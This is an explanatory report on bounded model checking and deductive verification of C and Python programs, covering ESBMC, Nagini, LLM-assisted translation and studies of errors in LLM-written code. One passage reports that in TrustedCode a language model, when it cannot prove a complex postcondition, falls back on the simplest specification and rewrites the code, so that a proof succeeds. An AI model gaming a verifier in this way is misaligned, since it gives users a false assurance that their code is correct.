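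With k = 2, the inductive step assumes that a is not 3 in two successive states. The value of a in the second state is the value of b in the first, so neither variable is 3 and the next swap cannot make a equal to 3. The base case holds because a is 1 and then 2. Together, the base case and the inductive step prove that a is never 3 in an endless loop, although the forward condition never holds.

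Increasing k does not always help. The previous section showed that a verifier rejects q ≤ x as an invariant of the division program, although it is true after every pass when y is positive. With unbounded integers, k-induction cannot prove it either. For any k, the induction step fails from a state with x = k, y = 1, q = 1 and r = 2k. The property holds in k successive states, as q rises from 1 to k, and fails in the next one. Adding the equation x = y·q + r again solves the problem, because it excludes such starting states.

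Tools therefore try to find additional invariants automatically. ESBMC computes a range of possible values for each variable. These ranges help with many programs but cannot express an equation between several variables. *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) used linear relations between variables and found that some programs that were hard to prove by the inductive step could be proved through the forward condition. Linear relations cannot express the division equation, because it multiplies y by q.

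### Harnesses

A bounded model checker needs a starting point, and it usually checks one function or a small group of functions at a time. For this the user writes a *harness*, a short program that sets up the inputs, calls the code under test and states the property. A harness for the division function in CBMC might look like this:

```
void check_divide() {
    unsigned x = nondet_uint(), y = nondet_uint(), q, r;
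    __CPROVER_assume(x <= 15 && 1 <= y && y <= 15);
    divide(x, y, &q, &r);
    __CPROVER_assert(x == y*q + r && r < y, "correct division");
}
```

It looks like a unit test, except that x and y are *symbolic inputs*, which means that the solver may choose any value of the right type for them. The assumption discards every run in which its condition is false, and the solver searches the remaining runs for one that violates the assertion. The assumption and assertion correspond to the precondition and postcondition of a Hoare triple.

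One of Cordeiro's examples uses a harness to find a right-angled triangle with whole-number sides. The harness assumes that x, y and z are positive whole numbers below 16,384, and asserts that x² + y² never equals z². Any counterexample gives the sides of such a triangle, such as 3, 4 and 5. The upper limit keeps the squares small enough for 32-bit arithmetic.

Contradictory assumptions make a check succeed whatever the function does. If the harness required both y ≥ 1 and y < 1, for example, no run would remain that could violate an assertion. Such a success is *vacuous*, meaning that it places no constraint on the program's behavior. A check is also vacuous if it has no properties to test. When Kroening and colleagues ran CBMC on their absolute-value function without the overflow check, CBMC reported "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" because the code contained no assertions. An assumption's position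 also matters, because an assumption affects only the assertions that come after it.

Functions often call libraries, read files or wait for messages. The harness can replace these operations with an *environment model*, a simplified stand-in such as a function that returns an arbitrary message. The check can miss real errors if this model leaves out behavior that the real environment can produce, and the tool can report errors that could never occur if the model includes behavior that the environment can't produce.

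### Comparison with deductive verification

| | Bounded model checking | Deductive verification |
|---|---|---|
| What the user writes | A harness and often a bound; many safety checks are built in | Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, plus variants for termination |
| What success means | No violation within the bound, or none at all for the inputs covered if the unwinding assertions also hold | The postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition, however many passes the loops make |
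| What failure provides | Usually a concrete run that violates the property | A condition that the solver could not prove, which may or may not point to a fault in the code |
| Main cost | Solver time and memory, which tend to grow with the bound | Human work on annotations and proofs |

For the division program, bounded model checking saves the user from finding the invariant and the variant, but the result covers only 240 pairs of inputs. If x could be as large as a million, the tool would have to unroll the loop a million times to cover the case y = 1. The deductive proof would stay the same, because its four verification conditions do not depend on the size of x.

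The extra time and memory needed for a higher bound depend heavily on the program. *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC*, a bachelor's thesis by Frânculescu (2026), measured both for six small programs on one computer. For bubble sort, which has one loop inside another, raising the bound from 10 to 100 increased the time from 0.22 to 32.58 seconds and the memory from 45 megabytes to 3.4 gigabytes. Two programs that rearrange linked lists did worse and timed out at high bounds. In practice, though, developers mostly choose small checks. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) measured a median run of 0.62 seconds in open-source projects.

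ESBMC's developers compare it with the deductive verifier SPARK. ESBMC can check unannotated code for overflows, invalid pointers and similar errors, even when several pointers refer to the same data. SPARK restricts such sharing and needs contracts from the programmer to prove anything beyond the absence of run-time errors, but with them it can prove that a function meets its full specification. The developers also acknowledge that ESBMC's results are bounded by default and that its counterexamples can be spurious if it uses a simplified model of the environment.

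The two approaches overlap more than the table shows. Like deductive verifiers, ESBMC accepts preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and can use a function's contract in place of its body when it checks the caller. Kroening and colleagues still list limited support for unbounded verification as a weakness of CBMC.

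## How do these tools handle Python and other languages?

CBMC and ESBMC began as tools for C, but most of the steps in the previous section work on a *GOTO program*, a simplified version of the source code that contains only assignments, jumps, assumptions and assertions. To support another language, developers write a *front end* that translates it into this form, and the unrolling, renaming and solving stay the same. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey by the tool's lead developer and two collaborators, gives this design as a main reason the tool could add so many languages after 2022.

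| Language | Bounded model checker | What the front end reads |
|---|---|---|
| C | CBMC | C source code |
| C | ESBMC | C source code, parsed by the Clang compiler |
| Java | JBMC | Bytecode, the output of the Java compiler |
| Rust | Kani | MIR, an intermediate form inside the Rust compiler |
| Solidity | ESBMC | Solidity source code |
| Python | ESBMC | The syntax tree from Python's own parser, with inferred types added |

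Most of these front ends reuse part of the language's own compiler. For C++, ESBMC first used a parser inherited from CBMC. It struggled with features added to the language after 2011, and users had to rewrite their code before they could check it. In 2023 ESBMC's developers replaced it with Clang's parser, which handles modern C++ and which they don't have to maintain themselves. Kani reuses more of the compiler by starting from MIR, where the Rust compiler has already worked out the type of every value. ESBMC now has a Rust front end that also starts from MIR.

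The front end also has to reproduce what the language means. Solidity is the main language for Ethereum's smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and can't be changed once they are running. In a *reentrancy* attack, a contract receiving a payment calls back for a second one before the paying contract has updated its records. C has no equivalent, so ESBMC's front end adds a possible callback at each external call, and the solver checks the cases with and without it. The tool found all the known weaknesses in a set of 50 contracts and raised no false alarms. Dantas and colleagues caution that the detection rate may be lower on unaudited contracts, because these 50 came from a collection of previously identified vulnerabilities.

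The errors a verifier needs to look for also vary with the language. The Rust compiler rejects most programs that could use memory after releasing it, an error that takes up much of the work of verifying C. A Rust verifier is therefore most useful for finding failed assertions and arithmetic overflow, which the compiler doesn't rule out, and for checking blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can switch off some of the compiler's memory rules.

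### Why Python is harder

Rust and Java compilers give every variable a type before the program runs, but Python does not. In Python, `a + b` may add two numbers, join two strings or call a method the programmer defined, depending on the values of `a` and `b` when the line runs. The same line can do different things on two passes through a loop. A formula for an SMT solver must specify which operation is meant, because adding integers and joining strings belong to different theories.

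Python lets programmers annotate a variable with a type, as in `x: int`, but the interpreter does not enforce the annotation. A caller can pass a string to a function whose parameter is annotated as an integer, and the program will run until some operation fails. If a verifier assumes the annotations are correct, its results apply only to runs in which the values match them. ESBMC has an option that compares the types of a function's arguments with its annotations and reports any mismatch.

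Integers are also difficult to model. Python's integers grow as needed, so the midpoint calculation from the first section cannot overflow in Python. A verifier that gives them a fixed width can raise false alarms and miss real errors. For example, x + 1 > x is true of every Python integer, but with signed 32-bit integers it fails at 2,147,483,647, where the sum wraps to a negative number. An assertion that the factorial of 13 is at most 2,147,483,647 is false in Python, because the factorial is 6,227,020,800. No signed 32-bit integer can exceed that limit, so the verifier misses the error unless it also checks for overflow.

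Python programs also rely heavily on libraries. NumPy, the standard library for numerical arrays, consists largely of compiled C code that a Python front end cannot parse. A verifier's developers must therefore write environment models for library functions one at a time, and a check is only as reliable as these models.

### From Python source to a formula

Farias, Menezes and colleagues (2024), in *ESBMC-Python*, presented what they describe as the first bounded model checker for Python. It processes a program in six steps:

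1. **Syntax tree.** The tool runs the Python interpreter and has its built-in `ast` module parse the source code. In the resulting tree, an assignment is a node with one branch for the variable and another for the value.
2. **Type inference.** The tool walks through the tree and adds a type wherever the programmer has not given one. From `x = 10` it infers that x is an integer, and from `y = x` that y has the same type as x. For `z = MyClass()` it uses the class, and for `x = foo()` the type of the value that `foo` returns.
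3. **Symbol table.** A converter turns the annotated tree into ESBMC's internal list of variables and functions. ESBMC's engine had no support for classes, so the converter expresses them through simpler constructs. When a program calls an inherited method, for example, the converter searches the base classes in the order in which the program lists them.
4. **GOTO program.** ESBMC reduces the functions in the table to assignments, jumps, assumptions and assertions.
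5. **Formula.** ESBMC unrolls the GOTO program up to the unwinding bound and builds the formula "C and not P", as it does for C.
6. **Solver.** An SMT solver, by default one called Boolector, looks for values that satisfy the formula.

Only the first three steps are specific to Python. The tool checks for failed assertions, division by zero, arithmetic overflow and out-of-bounds array accesses.

Farias and colleagues illustrate the process with a factorial function. In condensed form, their program is

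```
def factorial(n: int) -> int:
    return 1 if n == 0 or n == 1 else n * factorial(n - 1)

n: int = nondet_int()
__ESBMC_assume(1 <= n and n <= 5)
assert factorial(n) != 120
```

The call to `nondet_int` makes n a symbolic input, so the last three lines form a harness. With an unwinding bound of 5, the tool follows the recursion to the end for every permitted n and obtains

```
C:  1 ≤ n ≤ 5
    result = 1 if n = 1,  2 if n = 2,  6 if n = 3,  24 if n = 4,  120 if n = 5
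P:  result ≠ 120
```

The assertion is deliberately wrong. "C and not P" has exactly one solution, which the tool prints as the counterexample n = 5. Without the assumption, n could also be negative. The function would then call itself with ever smaller numbers and never reach 0 or 1, so no bound would be high enough.

To evaluate the tool, Farias and colleagues wrote 85 small programs in 15 categories, such as loops, classes and imports. Each category had at least one program with a failing assertion and one whose assertions all held. The tool classified every program correctly, and the average time per category was between 25 and 49 milliseconds. These programs now serve as regression tests in ESBMC's repository. They show that the supported features work as intended in simple cases, but give little indication of how much ordinary Python code the tool can handle.

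The paper uses this result to answer a question about "soundness", by which it means that the tool never reports a correct program as wrong. Meyer calls this completeness, as the first section explained. A reader who takes "soundness" in its usual sense would conclude that the tool misses no errors, which 85 test programs cannot establish.

### A division by zero in Ethereum's specification

Farias and colleagues also tried the tool on code that other people had written, a Python program in which the Ethereum Foundation publishes the rules of Ethereum's consensus protocol. The computers that run the blockchain, called nodes, use this protocol to agree on its state, based on votes by participants called validators, who put up money to take part. Teams that write node software in other languages have to match the Python program's behavior. Because an error in the protocol could compromise the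 whole network, Cassez, Fuller and Asgaonkar (2021) had already specified and verified much of an earlier version.

The program suits ESBMC-Python because every function has type annotations. It uses integer types of its own, such as `uint64` for whole numbers from 0 to 2^64 − 1, and the researchers had to add these to the tool. They then checked each function separately. For this they used an option that calls a function with arbitrary values of the right types, which amounts to a harness with no assumptions. The tool reported a division by zero in the function that calculates whole-number square roots. Upgrading Ethereum's *Part 3*, an annotated edition of the specification, gives the function as it was before the fix (the comments here are new):

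```
def integer_squareroot(n: uint64) -> uint64:
    x = n
    y = (x + 1) // 2            # a first estimate, about half of n
    while y < x:                # continue while the estimates get smaller
        x = y
        y = (x + n // x) // 2   # the average of x and n // x
    return x
```

The function should return the largest whole number whose square is at most n. It uses Newton's method. If x is larger than the square root of n, then n/x is smaller than the root, and the average of x and n/x is a better estimate. For n = 10, x takes the values 10, 5 and 3, and the function returns 3.

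Now let n be 2^64 − 1, the largest value that fits in the type:

- x starts at 2^64 − 1. Adding 1 gives 2^64, which does not fit and wraps to 0, so y is 0.
- Because 0 is less than x, the loop begins, and x becomes 0.
- The next line divides n by x, which is a division by zero.

The correct result is 4,294,967,295. Only the largest input causes the error, because x + 1 wraps only for that value and the later sums always fit. Each random test would have had a 1 in 2^64 chance of finding the error, but a tester who routinely tried the largest permitted value would have found it at once.

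The maintainers confirmed the problem. The release notes for version 1.4.0-beta.7 of the specification, *Denebian Whale*, list the fix as "Handle integer_squareroot bound case". The corrected function first checks whether n is the largest 64-bit value and, if so, returns 4,294,967,295.

In the real Python program, however, the sum does not wrap. The specification takes its `uint64` type from a library called remerkleable, which raises an error when a result is out of range. The function would have stopped at x + 1, before it reached the division. Because ESBMC modeled the type as wrapping, it found an input that does make the function fail, but it reported a division by zero instead of the out-of-range error. The division by zero could occur in node software that copied the function into a language whose 64-bit integers wrap, such as Go.

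Differences like these are a reason to run counterexamples on the original program. EthCheck, which checks the Ethereum specification with ESBMC, does this automatically by turning each reported problem into a test case and running it against the actual Python library.

Farias and colleagues warn that a division by zero in a blockchain can interrupt its service and help attackers. The danger was remote in this case, because only two other functions in the specification use the square root, according to Upgrading Ethereum. One always passes the same constant and gets 5. The other passes the total amount that active validators have at stake, to calculate their rewards. The specification counts this amount in billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency, so reaching 2^64 − 1 would take more than 18 billion ether, over a hundred times as many as exist. The function did violate its description,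 which makes no exception for large inputs. But a check that calls a function with arbitrary arguments can't show whether any caller would supply them.

### Limits that produce an error and limits that produce a success

ESBMC-Python has grown considerably since 2024 and now covers dictionaries, exceptions, string methods and parts of about a dozen standard modules. ESBMC's *Limitations* page still listed many gaps in May 2026. Many of them do little harm because the tool stops with an error, so the user knows that it hasn't checked the program. This happens, for example, with set comprehensions and with threads created inside a loop.

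A worse problem arises when a tool accepts a program but interprets it differently from Python. For example, ESBMC represents NumPy arrays as ordinary lists, and its versions of several functions, including sine and square root, return a fixed placeholder value whatever the argument. ESBMC then checks any assertion about the result of `np.sqrt(x)` against that placeholder instead of the square root of x. According to ESBMC's own description, these functions are suitable only for testing type inference.

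Programs with several threads can also pass when they should fail. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0, using these two lines:

```
tmp = counter
counter = tmp + 1
```

If both threads read the counter before either writes to it, both write 1, and one of the additions is lost. ESBMC can find such errors by trying different orders of execution. It finds this one in the equivalent C program, but reports "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" for the Python version. It switches between threads only at certain points, and its Python front end does not create such points where a function reads or writes a module's global variable. ESBMC therefore tries only orders in which one thread finishes both lines before the other begins. A separate check for competing writes flags the problem, but users have to turn it on.

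ESBMC also misses deadlocks in Python code. If one thread takes lock A and then lock B while another takes B and then A, each can end up waiting for the other forever. ESBMC's deadlock check covers only the locks in C's standard thread library. Python's locks use a different mechanism, so the tool reports success even though the program can deadlock.

Some of the other simplifications limit which runs the check covers. In the check, the `input` function returns an arbitrary string of at most 256 characters, so the check misses any error that needs a longer string. The clock advances by exactly one second each time the program reads it, so the check never considers two readings at the same moment. By contrast, ESBMC's *Supported Features* describes random numbers as arbitrary values within the permitted range, which includes everything the real functions could return.

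If a type annotation allows a value to be either an integer or a floating-point number, ESBMC treats it as floating-point throughout, so a correct claim about integers can fail in its model of the program. For example, Python can add 1 to the integer 9,007,199,254,740,992 and get the next integer. A standard 64-bit floating-point number can't represent that next integer, so in ESBMC the sum rounds back to the original value.

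ESBMC still seems to store ordinary Python integers in a fixed number of bits, at least by default, a weakness it already had in 2024. The counterexample in the factorial example shows n as a 32-bit number, and slides by Farias and colleagues from September 2024 list unbounded integers among the features still to come. The project's README, in a copy from June 2026, still lists arithmetic overflow among the errors the tool detects in Python code, although Python's own integers can't overflow. A fixed width is right for `uint64` and similar types, but the Ethereum example shows that the model also has to get the behavior at the limit right.

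### Hoare-style proof for Python

Bounded model checking is not the only way to verify Python. In 2018 Marco Eilers and Peter Müller presented Nagini, a deductive verifier that translates annotated Python into Viper, an intermediate language for verification. Viper's tools then produce verification conditions for an SMT solver. Nagini requires type annotations, and the programmer writes the contracts and loop invariants as function calls within the Python code. The division program from the second section, reduced to its quotient, would look roughly like this:

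```
def divide(x: int, y: int) -> int:
    Requires(x >= 0 and y > 0)
    Ensures(y * Result() <= x and x < y * (Result() + 1))
    q = 0
    r = x
    while y <= r:
        Invariant(x == y * q + r and r >= 0)
        r = r - y
        q = q + 1
    return q
```

Nagini treats integers as mathematical integers, which is correct for Python. The result holds for every nonnegative x and every positive y, however many times the loop runs. Libraries also need contracts, which someone writes by hand and Nagini assumes are correct without checking.

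Shu and colleagues made an earlier attempt at model checking for Python in 2019. They proposed rules for expressing Python programs in MSVL, a modelling, simulation and verification language with its own model checker. Farias and colleagues considered Shu's examples basic. They could not compare the two tools because they found no copy of Shu's software to download and its developers did not reply to them.

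### Having a language model translate the program

The verifiers for C and WhyML are older and more capable than any for Python, so some researchers have a language model rewrite the Python program in one of those languages. This avoids building a Python front end. The model can also choose types from context and replace a library call with code the verifier can handle.

Shivaji, Lobakhina and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Translation and Bounded Model Checking of Python Code*, translate Python into C and check the result with ESBMC. Their system found all the bugs they had planted in 23 Python programs, including overflows, out-of-bounds array accesses and concurrency errors. The language model could switch between ESBMC, tools that inspect the code without running it and tools that run it, so the result reflects the combination rather than ESBMC alone. The approach is limited to programs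 of 15 to 50 lines with bounded loops and fixed-size data structures. Because every program contained a bug, the test could not measure how often the system would raise false alarms about correct programs. False alarms are a particular concern for overflow, since a C translation can overflow where the original Python would produce a larger number.

Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, attempt full proofs. Their system gives a Python function to the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which adds type annotations and then translates the function into WhyML, the language of the deductive verifier Why3. The model also writes the preconditions, postconditions and invariants. Why3 tries to prove the result with the solver Alt-Ergo. If this fails, the model receives the error messages and the history of earlier attempts and tries again, up to ten times.

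The system proved nine of ten functions. Functions with only if-else statements took 1.5 tries on average, those with for-loops took 4, and those with while-loops took 5.5. Binary search took 8 tries, while summing an array, which looks much easier, took all 10. The one failure was bubble sort. The model referred to a nonexistent library, then wrote a complicated definition of its own, and the prover was still timing out on the tenth attempt.

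About half of the errors occurred because the model didn't know Why3's libraries, so it called functions without importing them or invented modules. Roughly another 30% were WhyML syntax mistakes, such as using Python's division sign. Danial and Khan also found that Why3's error messages gave the model little help. Ten functions are too few for the percentages to mean much. Claude Sonnet 4 was also well behind the strongest models by the time the study appeared, so a newer model might well avoid many of these errors.

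In both systems, the verifier checks only the translation, not the Python program. This limitation is more basic, and better knowledge of Why3 would not remove it. For example, `−7 // 2` is −4 in Python, which rounds down, but `−7 / 2` is −3 in C, which rounds integer division towards zero. Suppose a Python function uses `//` to halve an integer that is at least −7, and the programmer claims that the result is never below −3. If the model translates `//` as C's `/`, the verifier will confirm this claim even though it is false in Python.

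TrustedCode's results show how much a translation can differ from the original Python. The model's first versions of the array sum used a loop, and it got a proof only after replacing the loop with a recursive function. In binary search, the model first failed to translate Python's floating-point type, then tried real numbers, and finally switched to integers, which the solver could handle. The new versions may well compute the same results as the originals on the inputs that matter, but nothing in the system checks this, and nothing checks the contracts either. The system rewards any successful proof, and Danial and Khan observed that the model falls back on the simplest specification available when it cannot prove a complex postcondition.

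ESBMC-Python also verifies a translation, and its treatment of threads shows that such a translation can be wrong. But it applies the same written rules to every program, so developers can document and test a faulty rule, and correcting it fixes the error for every program checked afterwards. A language model produces a new translation each time, and any of them can contain a new mistake.

Translation errors are easier to detect when the verifier reports a counterexample, because one can run the original Python program on the same inputs, as EthCheck does, and see whether it fails. A successful verification produces no counterexample to check. One can still compare the Python program with its translation on many inputs, but such testing can't show that they agree on every input.

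## What errors has bounded model checking found in code written by language models?

Most of the evidence from ESBMC on code written by language models concerns C programs. The largest source is FormAI, a collection of programs that language models wrote and ESBMC labelled. ESBMC found errors in more than half of the programs in each of the collection's two versions. Lucas Cordeiro, ESBMC's lead developer, is one of FormAI's authors.

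### The 2023 study

Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, had GPT-3.5-turbo write 112,000 C programs. Because a model tends to return similar programs when it receives the same request repeatedly, each prompt combined one of 200 kinds of program, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "mathematical". Fixed instructions asked for at least 50 lines, creativity and code that compiles, but did not mention security. The researchers kept only the programs that compiled, which were over 90% of the output. The programs average 79 lines, and generating them took a day and cost about $200.

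ESBMC then sorted the programs into four groups. A program *failed* if ESBMC found a counterexample to one of its built-in properties, which rule out invalid pointers, array accesses out of bounds, arithmetic overflow, division by zero and memory leaks. It *passed* if the search ended without a counterexample. The other two groups are timeouts and programs on which ESBMC stopped with an error. The programs had no specifications, so a program that passed may not match its prompt. Tihanyi and colleagues note that correctness would be hard to define for a request such as a board game "in an artistic style".

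To save time, ESBMC ran for at most 30 seconds per program, with the unwinding bound set to 1 and unwinding assertions turned off. It therefore ignored executions that went past the bound without warning, and the dataset labels programs that passed as merely "not vulnerable up to bound k". ESBMC found counterexamples for 57,389 of the 112,000 programs, which is 51.24%, or 54.1% if the roughly 5,900 programs it could not process are left out. It found 197,800 violations in total, of which 88,049 were buffer overflows in functions that read input.

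### A program that adds two numbers

Tihanyi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the request "Provide a small C program that adds two numbers together". Without its messages to the user, GPT-3.5's answer was

```
int main() {
    int num1, num2, sum;
    scanf("%d", &num1);       // read the first number
    scanf("%d", &num2);       // read the second number
    sum = num1 + num2;
    printf("The sum is: %d\n", sum);
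}
```

ESBMC's counterexample leads to the line with the addition and names the violated property:

```
arithmetic overflow on add
!overflow("+", num1, num2)
```

If the user types 2,147,483,647 and 1, the sum does not fit in 32 bits and the program prints −2,147,483,648. The sum overflows for a quarter of all pairs of 32-bit integers, but for hardly any of the pairs a person would try.

When the researchers asked for a secure version, GPT-3.5 added a check that the user had typed a number, which leaves the overflow in place. GPT-4 did the same in their later study. They then asked GPT-4 specifically to prevent integer overflow, and it added this test:

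```
(number1 > 0 && number2 > INT_MAX - number1) ||
(number1 < 0 && number2 < INT_MIN - number1)
```

This is the usual correct test for overflow, although the later paper presents it as a failed repair. The condition is true exactly when the sum would be greater than INT_MAX or less than INT_MIN, the largest and smallest values of the type. If the program runs the test before the addition and stops when the condition is true, the addition cannot overflow.

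### Nine models and a longer search

Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, extended the collection to 331,000 programs from nine models. After removing near-duplicates, they analyzed 310,531 programs averaging 86 lines. They replaced the bound of 1 with k-induction, set no limit on k and gave ESBMC up to 500 seconds for each program. A pass under these settings covers runs of any length, but only for the kinds of error ESBMC can detect. It does not rule out others, such as SQL injection or weak cryptography.

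ESBMC found violations in 192,757 programs, or 62.07%. It verified 8.27%, ran out of time on 26.99% and stopped with an error on the remaining 2.67%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published percentages, excludes timeouts and errors.

| Model | Violation found | Verified | Timed out | Violations as a share of programs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 67.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 85% |
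| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.1% | 7.3% | 26.1% | 90% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.9% | 9.5% | 24.1% | 87% |
| Falcon2-11B | 63.2% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 8.4% | 25.9% | 88% |
| Falcon-180B | 62.1% | 6.5% | 28.7% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 93% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 52.7% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 77% |
| Llama2-13B | 51.3% | 12.4% | 31.8% | 81% |
| All | 62.1% | 8.3% | 27.0% | 88% |

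The researchers consider the differences between models minor and do not say which one is best. The ranking also depends on how one treats timeouts. GPT-4o-mini has the third-lowest share of programs with violations, but the highest share among programs with a verdict, because ESBMC timed out on so many of its programs. It also has the fewest violations per line of code.

ESBMC found 765,366 violations, about four for each program in which it found any. Two of the 33 error types account for two-thirds of them. Use of a NULL pointer, which holds no valid address, makes up 37.8%, and buffer overflow in `scanf` makes up 28.0%. Other invalid pointers add 9.7%, and all arithmetic overflows about 9%. The mix varies by model. NULL pointers account for 60.5% of the violations in Gemma-7B's programs but only 22.4% in GPT-4o-mini's, where `scanf` overflows are the most common error.

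### What counts as a vulnerability

Both papers call every program with a violation "vulnerable". In security, a vulnerability usually means a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and many of these violations don't obviously qualify. When the adding program overflows, the person who typed two huge numbers only sees a wrong answer. The same overflow is dangerous if the program uses the result to set how much memory it reserves, since it may reserve too little and write past the end. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that ESBMC also reports safety problems, meaning failures that involve no attacker, while some other datasets concentrate on exploitable flaws. Excluding arithmetic overflow would remove only about 9% of the violations in the second version, so the two most common types matter more.

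The `scanf` label covers errors of very different severity. A call such as `scanf("%s", name)` copies whatever the user types into the array `name`, however small the array is. A long enough input causes a buffer overflow, which overwrites other data and may let an attacker take control of the program. The second paper also reports a buffer overflow for each of the two `scanf` calls in a GPT-4 program that adds two integers. But reading an integer with `%d` stores one integer in a variable that has room for one, so it cannot write past the end of the variable. A number too large for the variable does cause undefined behavior in C, meaning the language standard allows any result. The first paper describes the same problem in GPT-3.5's program as an integer overflow, which is closer to the truth. The published totals do not separate calls that read text from calls that read numbers.

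Many of the NULL pointer violations probably come from programs that request memory with C's `malloc` function and don't check the result. `malloc` returns NULL if it cannot supply the memory. This will almost never happen in an 86-line program on an ordinary computer, but the error can matter on a small embedded device or when an attacker can choose the size of the request.

### Whether the counterexamples are real

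Both studies checked complete programs, in which the symbolic inputs mostly stand for what a user might type. This makes the counterexamples more realistic than those for an isolated function with arbitrary arguments, because a user can enter a value such as 2,147,483,647.

Tihanyi and colleagues went further in 2023 and claimed that counterexamples rule out false positives. This would be true only if ESBMC's model of C and its libraries were exact, but running ESBMC on the programs exposed seven bugs in the tool. In the second study they reported seventeen bugs, including faults in the check for unsigned overflow and in k-induction, and claimed only that counterexamples reduce the likelihood of false positives. They did not estimate how many labels these bugs affected. Running the compiled programs on the inputs from the counterexamples would test the labels directly, at least for errors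 that need only unusual input.

The researchers describe their percentages as lower bounds, since a longer search could find errors in programs that timed out. Counting every run that ended in a timeout or error as a possible violation gives an upper bound of 91.7% for the second version. These bounds don't account for false alarms.

The number of programs in which ESBMC finds violations depends heavily on the time limit and the bound. Tihanyi and colleagues tried 23 combinations of settings on 1,000 randomly chosen programs, and the number with violations ranged from 25 to 491. The lowest figure came from unlimited unrolling with ten seconds per program, which left 887 programs without a verdict. The highest came from k-induction with 300 seconds per program. In that run ESBMC also verified 47.1% of the programs and timed out on 2.5%, whereas in the full dataset it verified 8.27% and timed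 out on 26.99%, despite having more time per program. Chance cannot explain such a large gap, so something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the version of ESBMC or the load on the machine, which was checking up to 192 programs at once.

### Comparison with real projects and human programmers

The prompts asked for small, creative example programs, which often read input from the keyboard without much checking. In a larger project, the code that parses input may be separate from the code that uses it, and other developers may have reviewed both. Tihanyi and colleagues defended using small programs by arguing that developers mostly used language models to write small pieces of code, which was reasonable in 2023 but is much less so now. In both studies, they also counted how often C's 32 keywords appear and found frequencies similar to those in Big-Vul, a collection of functions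 from open-source projects. This is weak evidence that the programs resemble real code, because a program can use `if` as often as a real project does and still never check its input. They leave open whether the verified programs were better written or simply took no input from a user.

Neither study ran ESBMC on programs written by people. Dantas and colleagues write that the defects in FormAI are similar in kind to those in human code, but this does not show whether language models make them more often than people do.

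*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) makes that comparison for C++, using 8,918 solutions to programming-contest problems, some written by people and the rest by models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Besides ESBMC, the study used two static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, and *sanitizers*, which are checks that a compiler adds to a program to report memory errors and similar faults while it runs on test inputs.

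| Tool and what it reports | Human programs | Machine-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| ESBMC: violation, among programs with a verdict | 60.1% | 56.9% |
| Sanitizers: fault during tests, among programs that compiled | 2.6% | 9.3% |
| Cppcheck: warning from static analysis | 45% | 33–46%, depending on the model |
| Clang-tidy: warning from static analysis | 59.2% | 27.7–33.6%, depending on the model |

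ESBMC found violations in human programs about as often as in machine-written ones, and at a rate close to FormAI's. So a violation rate of 50 or 60% is not by itself evidence that language models write worse code than people. However, the sanitizers detected faults in the machine-written programs 3.6 times as often as in the human ones. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, summarize the same comparison more cautiously and put the ratio for confirmed faults at about two to one.

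One possible explanation is that contest problems limit the input, for instance to a list of at most 1,000 entries, and contestants do not check for anything larger. A model checker that allows arbitrary input will then report violations in both correct and incorrect solutions, while the tests stay within the limits and so identify solutions that fail on permitted input. The first two rows of the table also cover different sets of programs, because ESBMC reached a verdict on only 3,559 of them.

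### Studies of newer models

The models in FormAI, including GPT-3.5-turbo, date from 2023 and 2024, so the error rates of their programs do not describe the code that today's models write. Nobody has repeated the study on a similar scale with current models. A few smaller studies from 2026 used newer models, though not the most capable ones.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave 500 prompts to each of seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts covered tasks where security matters, such as allocating memory and storing passwords. The researchers, who founded Cobalt AI, analyzed the 3,500 outputs with their own tool, COBALT. It reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of them, from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. But the SMT solver Z3 produced a solution for only 1,055 findings, which cover at most 30% of the outputs. COBALT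 based the other findings only on patterns in the code.

Even the findings with a solution are weaker than a model checker's counterexample. COBALT does not translate the whole program into a formula. It looks for a suspicious pattern, such as

`malloc(n * sizeof(int))`

with no check on the size of n. It then asks Z3 whether some 32-bit number n makes the product wrap around to a value smaller than n. With four-byte integers, n = 2^30 + 1 does, because the product wraps to 4. The program would then reserve space for one integer while expecting space for a billion. This formula has a solution whatever the rest of the program does, so it is really the pattern that decides whether COBALT reports an error. The formula does not show that n can become so large in the program. On a typical 64-bit machine, moreover, the multiplication uses 64 bits, and four times a nonnegative 32-bit number always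 fits.

Blain and Noiseux wrote test programs for seven hand-picked findings and confirmed six of them, including four memory errors. Some of the errors are therefore real, but we can't estimate how many from such a small, selected sample.

Blain and Noiseux also compared COBALT with six static analysis tools on 250 outputs from an earlier round. COBALT had 90 findings with a Z3 solution, and the other tools flagged only two of those outputs, both because of a different problem in the same code. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the tools cannot detect this kind of overflow. But by their own account, CodeQL, one of the six tools, generally looks for a path by which untrusted input reaches the calculation, and COBALT's formula omits that condition. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of COBALT's findings are errors that the other tools missed and which are false alarms.

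Mahmud and colleagues used a real model checker but much smaller language models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. Four of these models wrote C++ code from sections of public requirements documents. Most of the output did not compile or contained unfinished functions, so the researchers ran the model checker, ESBMC, only on the usable part, which came from 6% of the runs. They checked each function separately with arbitrary arguments, a bound of 8 and a limit of 30 seconds.

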